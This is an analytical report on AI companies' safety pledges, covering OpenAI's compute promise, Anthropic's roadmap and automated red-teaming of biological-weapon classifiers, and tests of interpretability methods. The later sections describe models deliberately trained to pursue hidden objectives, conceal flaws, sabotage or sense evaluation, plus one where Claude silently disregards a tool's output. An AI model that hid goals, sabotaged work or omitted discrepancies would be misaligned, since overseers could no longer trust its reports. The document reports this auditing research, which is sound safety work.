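Grants are easier to trace. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund's first priority was better ways to evaluate and red-team models, which is more relevant to misuse than to interpretability. The fund is more plausibly a result of the White House commitments than any of the paper counts, because the companies had promised to set up or join such a forum and founded this one within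 a week of the July announcement. Still, $10 million is very little for companies of this size, and it pays for other people's research.

Some companies have provided tools as well as money. In July 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features. Training hundreds of them is expensive, but Delaney and colleagues note that universities are well suited to interpretability because much of it doesn't require the largest models. A release like this can therefore support many papers that would not be counted as Google's. It is still an output, and controlled tests are needed to measure how much the features explain.

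### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

Only one well-known promise from this period gave a figure for a research input. On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House announcement, OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. The company said that, over four years, it would devote to this problem a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

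The plan covered interpretability directly because the team meant to automate the search for problems inside models. It also mentioned robustness, but this meant finding bad behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI described its work on misuse as separate and already under way.

The promise sounds precise, but it isn't. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never learned how the company would calculate the share. One of his sources described three possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, they would work out roughly like this:

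| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The pledge was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it did not grow with the company's capacity. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units, five units a year would be 0.5% of its capacity. Many people still took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

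Kahn's six sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It got a far smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and the rest of the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

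In a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

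These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise as worded. The pledge covered four years, the team lasted less than one, and the last row of the table allows for 1% in the first year. The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a company that planned to deliver most of the computing power later could have told the team so. The New Yorker's account is stronger still. It reports that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic.

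Announcing the pledge may itself have helped OpenAI keep staff. Leike called the plan "a pretty effective retention tool", and The New Yorker estimated that the promised computing power could be worth more than $1 billion, about a hundred times the initial AI Safety Fund.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. The move had some merit, since researchers who work close to a product may have more influence on it. But many of the company's safety researchers left. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more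 departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman.

That summer, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI how it would honour the 20% commitment or, if it would not, what share of its computing power it gave to safety research. The company replied that it was still keeping the promise and would allocate the 20% to safety-related research over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not disclose the share the senators had asked about.

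The reply is partly right, since OpenAI did say in the 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But it dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent systems and described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as additional work. If testing and safeguards for those products count towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target largely with work it would have had to do anyway. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI has not published a figure that would let anyone check its progress.

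## Companies' reports on their own goals

Companies know their own research budgets, team sizes and unpublished results, which outsiders have to estimate. But their reports on their pledges mostly describe what they do, without disclosing how much they do or how well it works. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap goes further by setting goals with deadlines and recording what became of them. Two of those goals concern the subjects of the research clause, and only the one on misuse led to a number that readers can examine.

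### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

Anthropic opened a web page on its voluntary commitments in November 2024. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reports that the page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, a period starting around the time of the White House announcement. The page, now part of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, arranges the company's work by subject and notes the related pledges under most subjects.

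On a web page dated 19 November 2024 and edited at least once afterwards, Anthropic listed eight sets of commitments, including the 2023 White House pledge. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted the pledge from the page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as replying that this "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix. By 28 August 2025 Anthropic had restored the pledge to the list.

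The notes on related pledges in Anthropic's current hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, do not name the 2023 White House pledge. Anthropic links its risk assessments to the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul summit commitments, for example, but it doesn't link any activity to the 2023 pledge, so a reader can't tell from the hub what the company did to keep the research clause. The omission isn't evidence of another removal, because the notes in earlier versions also left the pledge out when it was on the list.

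The hub also has little on the research itself. In the archived version dated 2024, Anthropic said it regularly published research on safety, interpretability and social impacts, and studied how to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. The 2026 version has almost the same two sentences. The main addition is a short description of newer classifiers that also monitor the model's internal activity. These classifiers at least combine the two subjects of the research clause, interpretability and robustness against misuse.

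Anthropic's hub mentions a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, an initial $150 million for a fellowship programme and $200 million for research on AI's economic effects. It gives no sum for interpretability or for research on misuse, although publishing a total budget would not reveal a safeguard's weak points.

The Brennan Center for Justice asked other signatories for statements, and in one letter it listed the sources it already had on the recipient's progress. Its only source on the White House commitments was an initial press release. For the separate elections accord, it at least had the company's written answer to a senator.

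### The G7 questionnaire

The closest thing to a common report is a questionnaire on how companies follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects the answers. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the launch to 7 February 2025 and the first 19 responses to that April. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

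Several White House signatories took part. *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (Zawya, 2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The table of submissions in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) adds Amazon. Amazon's report is 23 pages long and Anthropic's is 10.

One question covers how an organisation advances "research and investment" in eight subjects, including interpretability and robustness. It is closer to the research clause than any indicator in the scorecard by Wang and colleagues. But because the question covers all eight subjects together, a company can answer it without giving details on any of them.

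Anthropic (2025) answered the question in one sentence, which refers readers to five sections of the Transparency Hub. One of them contains the hub's passing mention of interpretability research, but the hub's sentence on jailbreak research is in a cybersecurity section that the answer doesn't list. The five sections include some descriptions of red-teaming but no spending figures, staff numbers or research results. Anthropic probably does the most interpretability research of any signatory, judging by the paper counts, but its answer reported almost nothing about that work.

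The OECD's analysis of the first round, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, draws on submissions from 20 organisations. Zawya, reporting on the study, said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the evidence consists of the organisations' own accounts from a single round.

Later rounds of reporting could improve if companies answered the same questions every year. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in June and invites participants to update their reports annually, with a deadline of 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next review. It stressed that a streamlined process would help small and medium-sized firms take part (OECD, 2026). A simpler form may attract more companies, but the research clause needs more detail from the few that do most of the research.

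### From firm commitments to public goals

Anthropic has made more specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023, two months after the White House announcement. The original policy consisted mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable of helping people make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

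Anthropic (2026) credits this policy with progress against misuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This claim of cause and effect is more direct than any made for the research clause, because Anthropic names the requirement, the technique and the date, but it is still the company's own account. Anthropic adds that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. They may have followed its example, or they may have responded to the same danger with the same obvious tool.

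Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic says it was hard to know when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that clear warning signs would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but this mostly didn't happen. Some later requirements also looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

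Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave staff a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could force the company to stop work. The company further argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. Some stricter measures that used to be commitments, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, are now recommendations. The company also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its own future work. It describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them.

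The old commitment to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards in some circumstances. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but the second also allowed it when a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they think dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now cause less of a scandal. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company can.

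### The goal on automated red-teaming

Anthropic's bug bounty for jailbreaks has hundreds of participants. In the Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method by 1 January 2027 that "outperforms the collective contributions" of all of them. The method would probably be largely automated. The company wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than the bounty participants, including large state-sponsored teams.

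On 19 October 2026, more than ten weeks early, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had built an automated system and compared it with participants in its bounties between 20 April and 11 September. Those bounties tested the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's work with the best human submission on eight bounty questions, each with three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

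The result is very unlikely to be luck. If the system and the best human were evenly matched and the pairs were independent, the system would have a 1 in 2²³ chance, or about one in eight million, of winning all 23 pairs that had a winner. The pairs were not independent, because a trick that beats one generation of classifier may well beat the next. But even if each question counts only once, the chance of coming out ahead on all eight is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256.

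The design of the comparison is more open to doubt. Anthropic had promised to outperform the participants' collective contributions, but the 24 pairs compare its system with the best single submission. If participants found 30 different ways past a classifier and the system found only one, which was better than any of theirs, the system would win even though engineers would have learned of many more holes to close from the bounty. Anthropic also judged the system's findings "more substantial in aggregate", which is closer to the original promise, but it gave no figures for that judgement.

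Anthropic also didn't explain in the announcement how it decided which of two attacks was better, although it said it planned to publish a longer account. The publicly stated goal didn't specify the questions, the classifiers or the scoring, so outsiders can't tell whether the company settled these before it saw any results. The comparison covers only biological weapons, and a system that excels at extracting virology information from a chatbot may be worse at getting it to help with a cyberattack.

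Despite these doubts, this is evidence of progress at the third of the five levels, the performance of methods in tests. But the progress is in attack, and a better way of finding weaknesses makes a model safer only if engineers then fix them. The system's success suggests that all three generations of classifiers still had weaknesses that the bounty hunters had missed.

### The goal on interpretability

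The Roadmap included interpretability in a wider goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", due on 1 October 2026. The constitution is Anthropic's public statement of the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The company promised to keep the public text up to date, systematically check its training data against the constitution, and carry out "alignment assessments" of whether the models behaved in the spirit of the document. These assessments would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". Anthropic would also test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned and publish the findings.

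Anthropic reported on this goal on 19 October too, 18 days after the deadline. It said the constitution was public and current. It used an automated assessment to measure how well models followed the constitution, and published the results for every model it assessed. Interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it. Anthropic had also used deliberately flawed models to test its arguments about alignment and had published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

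Anthropic soon stopped running the check on training data routinely, because it had examined a representative sample and found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. A later run on another sample also found nothing. Dropping the check for that reason seems sensible, and the result is useful to other companies.

Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. It did not grade the goal as met or missed. The only specific promise it retained was to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. That promise is unrelated to interpretability. On the same day, Anthropic added two policy goals, with deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027. Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal, although Anthropic still expects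 to be running systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams.

The interpretability goal set no competing method, baseline or threshold, so it could not produce a score like 23 out of 24 or show how far the company had progressed. By contrast, the red-teaming goal named a competitor to beat, and researchers could compare how people and the automated system performed against the same classifiers. The interpretability goal required only that assessments "incorporate" certain findings. A single paragraph in a system card would meet that requirement, and so would a method reliable enough for Anthropic to base its release decision on.

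Interpretability is also harder to score than an attack. A tester can read a chatbot's answer and see whether it contains the forbidden instructions, but nobody knows for certain what aims a released model has, so it is hard to mark a finding about them right or wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known flaws in models. Anthropic could, for example, have prepared 20 flawed models, counted how many its investigators caught with and without interpretability tools, and set a target for the difference. The goal did include tests on deliberately misaligned models, which might have produced such a number, but those tests were the part that Anthropic carried out less extensively than it had intended.

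### Setting, grading and retiring one's own goals

Anthropic's main argument for public goals is that they work as a "forcing function". Many safety measures need people from different departments to work together. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses, for example, involves the researchers who train it, the engineers who run it and the staff who hear from biologists it has blocked by mistake. If the company has announced a goal publicly, they all know that it matters and that failure would be embarrassing. Anthropic also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals.

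Anthropic's best example is the ASL-3 safeguards, but it built them under a stricter policy meant to make such safeguards a condition of launching new models. The Roadmap has no such condition, and the only penalty for falling short is embarrassment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The success of ASL-3 is therefore good evidence that a promise with consequences can improve robustness against misuse, but weaker evidence that a Roadmap goal can.

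By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had graded six goals from its Roadmap. It counted five as achieved, one of them only "broadly", retired the sixth, and marked none as missed. The "broadly" achieved goal was a prototype of extremely secure working environments. Anthropic had moved its deadline from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on other security work, and then did little on the physical security that such environments would need.

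A company that picks goals it thinks it can achieve can be expected to meet most of them, so a high success rate doesn't show that publishing the goals made a difference. Anthropic might have built the automated red-teaming system anyway, since it had an obvious use for one and its models were getting better at this kind of work. Nothing in the Roadmap suggests that the White House pledge prompted either goal.

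Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes and decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough. The policy therefore depends on trust in Anthropic, and he doubts that people would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as much if they adopted similar policies. In his view, the old safety levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it had not done what it agreed to do.

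The retired goal shows why this objection is hard to answer. Anthropic says in the Roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it "can't execute" them. Retiring the alignment goal would follow that rule if the company had learned that other goals were more useful, but would break it if the work had proved too hard or its staff were too busy. Anthropic gave a clear reason for ending the checks on training data but didn't say why it had done fewer tests on flawed models than planned, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

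The same difficulty had arisen earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several shortfalls. It had completed one round of evaluations, which the policy required every three months, three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed work. The delay was trivial and the company deserves credit for admitting it, but a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a missed deadline by allowing itself more time.

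The critics may undervalue Anthropic's public archive of its previous goals, though. Without it, nobody outside the company would know that Anthropic had intended to run more tests on misaligned models than it did. The research clause is too vague for outsiders to detect such a shortfall.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about version 3 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think that near-term goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, and that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

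Each year a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. These reviews don't cover the grades on the Roadmap. But an outside expert who saw all 24 pairs of attacks could tell fairly quickly whether the system won 23 of them.

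Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Neither of these two goals included such a minimum, which would be especially useful for interpretability. If Anthropic had promised a certain number of researchers for its alignment assessments, readers could still check whether that many were working on them after the company retired the goal.

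## Controlled tests of interpretability methods

Researchers can score interpretability methods by testing them on deliberately flawed models and counting how often each method finds the flaw. Anthropic's goal on interpretability produced no such score. In such tests from 2025 and 2026, some of the newest methods worked better than those of 2023 and 2024, but much simpler methods often did as well or better.

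### How the methods work

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model then revises the list. Researchers call the list at a particular layer an activation. Interpretability methods differ mainly in how they get information from activations.

The simplest method is a probe. To build one for harmful requests, researchers label a set of requests as harmful or harmless and record the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, on each request. They then fit a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for the rest. For a toy activation of (2, 0, 1) and weights of (1, −1, 3), the sum is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, and a probe with a cut-off of 4 would flag the request. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it detects only the concept its builders chose. A steering vector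 uses a similar idea to change the model's behaviour. Researchers subtract the activations for one kind of prompt from those for another, and add the difference to the model's activations while it runs.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to use them "to discover unknowns", sets out the design. An encoder turns an activation x into another list z, which can be longer than x but has only a few numbers that aren't zero. A decoder then uses z to make a copy of x, written x̂. In a common version, training minimises

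‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many entries of z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

Circuit tracing connects features to each other. For a single prompt, researchers estimate how much each active feature contributed to the answer and draw the main contributions as a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6. Testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. In the graph,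 a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

Newer methods describe activations in words. A lens is a fixed mathematical map from an activation at a middle layer to the words it points towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. An activation oracle is more flexible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it as a copy of the model with extra training in answering questions about an activation that researchers insert into it, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. *LatentQA* describes an earlier system of this type, whose developers had to build a dataset of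 activations paired with questions and answers.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't require known answers. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate rebuild. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

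1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the error is 30% of that distance, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score means the description carries a lot of information about the activation, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

Most of these tools did not exist in usable form when the companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Anthropic's research index, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, dates the company's first large set of sparse autoencoder features, taken from a one-layer model, to October 2023. Features from a commercial model followed in May 2024, and circuit tracing in March 2025. The range of tools has clearly grown, but this only shows progress in outputs.

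### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model, and much more once the team asked what the technique could do.

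In one of the resulting tests, published in March 2025, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They built some detectors from sparse autoencoder features and, as the baseline, trained a simple probe on the raw activations. The probe did better on kinds of prompts that were not in the training examples, and autoencoders trained specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. A likely reason is that an autoencoder copies activations imperfectly, so a detector that works from the copy loses information that a probe can use.

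*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, covers hundreds of concepts rather than harmful intent alone, and found much the same. A simple method based on the difference between average activations was best at detecting a concept. An ordinary written instruction, which uses no interpretability, was best at making a model talk about a concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

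*MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the same year, tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that carry out a known task, or the place where the model stores a known intermediate value. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's raw activations for finding stored values, while a method trained on labelled examples did best. The benchmark separated stronger methods from weaker ones, and Mueller and colleagues said it increased their confidence that the field had made real progress.

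A smaller test from Anthropic found better results for features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 questions with two possible answers each to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a single feature related to refusal, and turning it down brought accuracy back to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature matters. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and a fair judgement of the method would also require testing a plain steering vector, which might restore just as much accuracy.

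Nanda says that, in his team's experience, sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. It is reasonable to divide the work this way, because researchers can't train a probe for a problem they haven't imagined. A test in which researchers look for an unknown flaw is therefore fairer to sparse autoencoders than one in which they look for a named concept.

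### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four teams then tried to find it without being told what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about an imaginary Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. To win, a team had to discover that the model was doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finding individual biases was not enough.

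Three of the four teams uncovered the planted objective. All three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. The result shows that a skilled team with full access can uncover a planted objective, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability, because a team that found the fake Oxford documents in the training data had practically found the answer.

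Later experiments made this problem clearer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have mainly been a way to search the training data for incriminating text. A model that develops a bad aim by itself might have no such text in its training data.

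In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version of the game. They trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA on general text that did not include the fake study, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors that couldn't search the training data found the hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

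This test is probably the best evidence that interpretability methods have improved since 2023. There is no 2023 score to compare against, but the test compared sparse autoencoders, the main technique of that period, with a 2026 technique on the same model, using the same auditor and the same kind of training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

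Some choices in the experiment favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the general idea behind them. A real auditor would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules gave it too little credit. The change seems fair, but it helps the NLA, which produces that kind of evidence.

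A 15% success rate is also too low for an auditor to rely on. If attempts were independent, an auditor would need 15 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success (0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.09). Perhaps two of the 15 resulting reports would be right, and the auditor would have to work out which. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fake study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

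Models that don't hide their sabotage are much easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Coin flips would classify all five correctly one time in 32. The test covered the audit as a whole, so it can't show how much any interpretability tool contributed.

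### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective may happen to suit one tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has released. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

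The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent was run 16 times against each target with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The tools that improved most on this baseline did not use the model's internals. In the best one, a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as raw text, without the usual chat format. This raised success to 58.0%. Two similar tools also beat the baseline. Success was 51.6% when the helper supplied the start of the target's answer, and 53.2% when it had the target write the user's side of the conversation.

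Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, a lens and two kinds of steering. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had built the target model.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average change from chat alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 |
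| Sample chats showing it | Examples of evasive answers | +0.9 |
| Documents describing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 |
| Sample chats showing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 |

The four groups are the same size, and the changes average roughly zero. Much of this is due to one tool, steering the target towards honesty, which cut success to 22.3% because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. The other four tools together improved on chat by about three points. Activation oracles and one type of steering helped most, while sparse autoencoders and the lens added little.

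Some large successes do not show up in the averages. In one set of models with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools that did not use the models' internals each found it in 15.

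Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator agent. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Some of the low scores may therefore be due more to the investigator than to the tools, and a stronger model might do better with the same evidence.

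The targets also have weaknesses. Narrow extra training leaves unusually readable traces in a model, so a flaw that developed gradually might be harder to find. Text completion also suits models trained on documents, because they may reproduce what they read. Some targets may not even have the intended flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

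The paper's own method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven. A low score on the other six would mean little, because an auditor can't find a behaviour that isn't there. However, the main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, and Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of these showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model.

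### How accurate the descriptions are

NLA descriptions are in plain language, which makes them easy to read and believe, but NLAs produce false claims about the text a model has just read at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate". Given a passage on Korean history, for example, an NLA might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. NLAs get the broad theme right more often than the details, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

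False claims about what a model believes are much harder to catch than false claims about the text, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by changing how test-like a situation was and watching whether the NLA's signs of suspicion changed too. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were too small to be meaningful. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being in a test also moved the measure in the expected direction. These results support using NLAs to compare situations, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means the model is suspicious 20% of the time. On one test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion.

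Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) introduced a benchmark that penalises vague and invented answers, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The original training recipe scored 0.244. A revised recipe with the same amount of training data scored 0.435, and the largest gain came from switching to conversational data. This is measurable progress in less than a year, and the comparison with the old recipe is fair. However, the same researchers designed both the benchmark and the improvements, and they describe the benchmark as unfinished.

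The choice of layer can matter more than any of these improvements. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles, using models trained to keep a secret word. On one model, the oracle was right 6% of the time when it read an activation from halfway through the layers, and 41% of the time when the activation came from three-quarters of the way through. The researchers could choose the better layer because they knew the answers. An auditor could use planted secrets to choose a layer and then look for real secrets there, but would have to assume that both kinds show up at the same layer.

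### The dispute over research direction

These results have changed what interpretability researchers try to do. Their original goal was to reverse-engineer a model almost completely. If they understood every important mechanism, they could in principle say with confidence that none was deceptive.

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned away from that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes a switch to "pragmatic interpretability", or working on specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. In Nanda's version, researchers choose an important goal, find a similar task they can test today, and check their methods against that task. They can explore freely, but after about two weeks they should look for an objective test of their findings.

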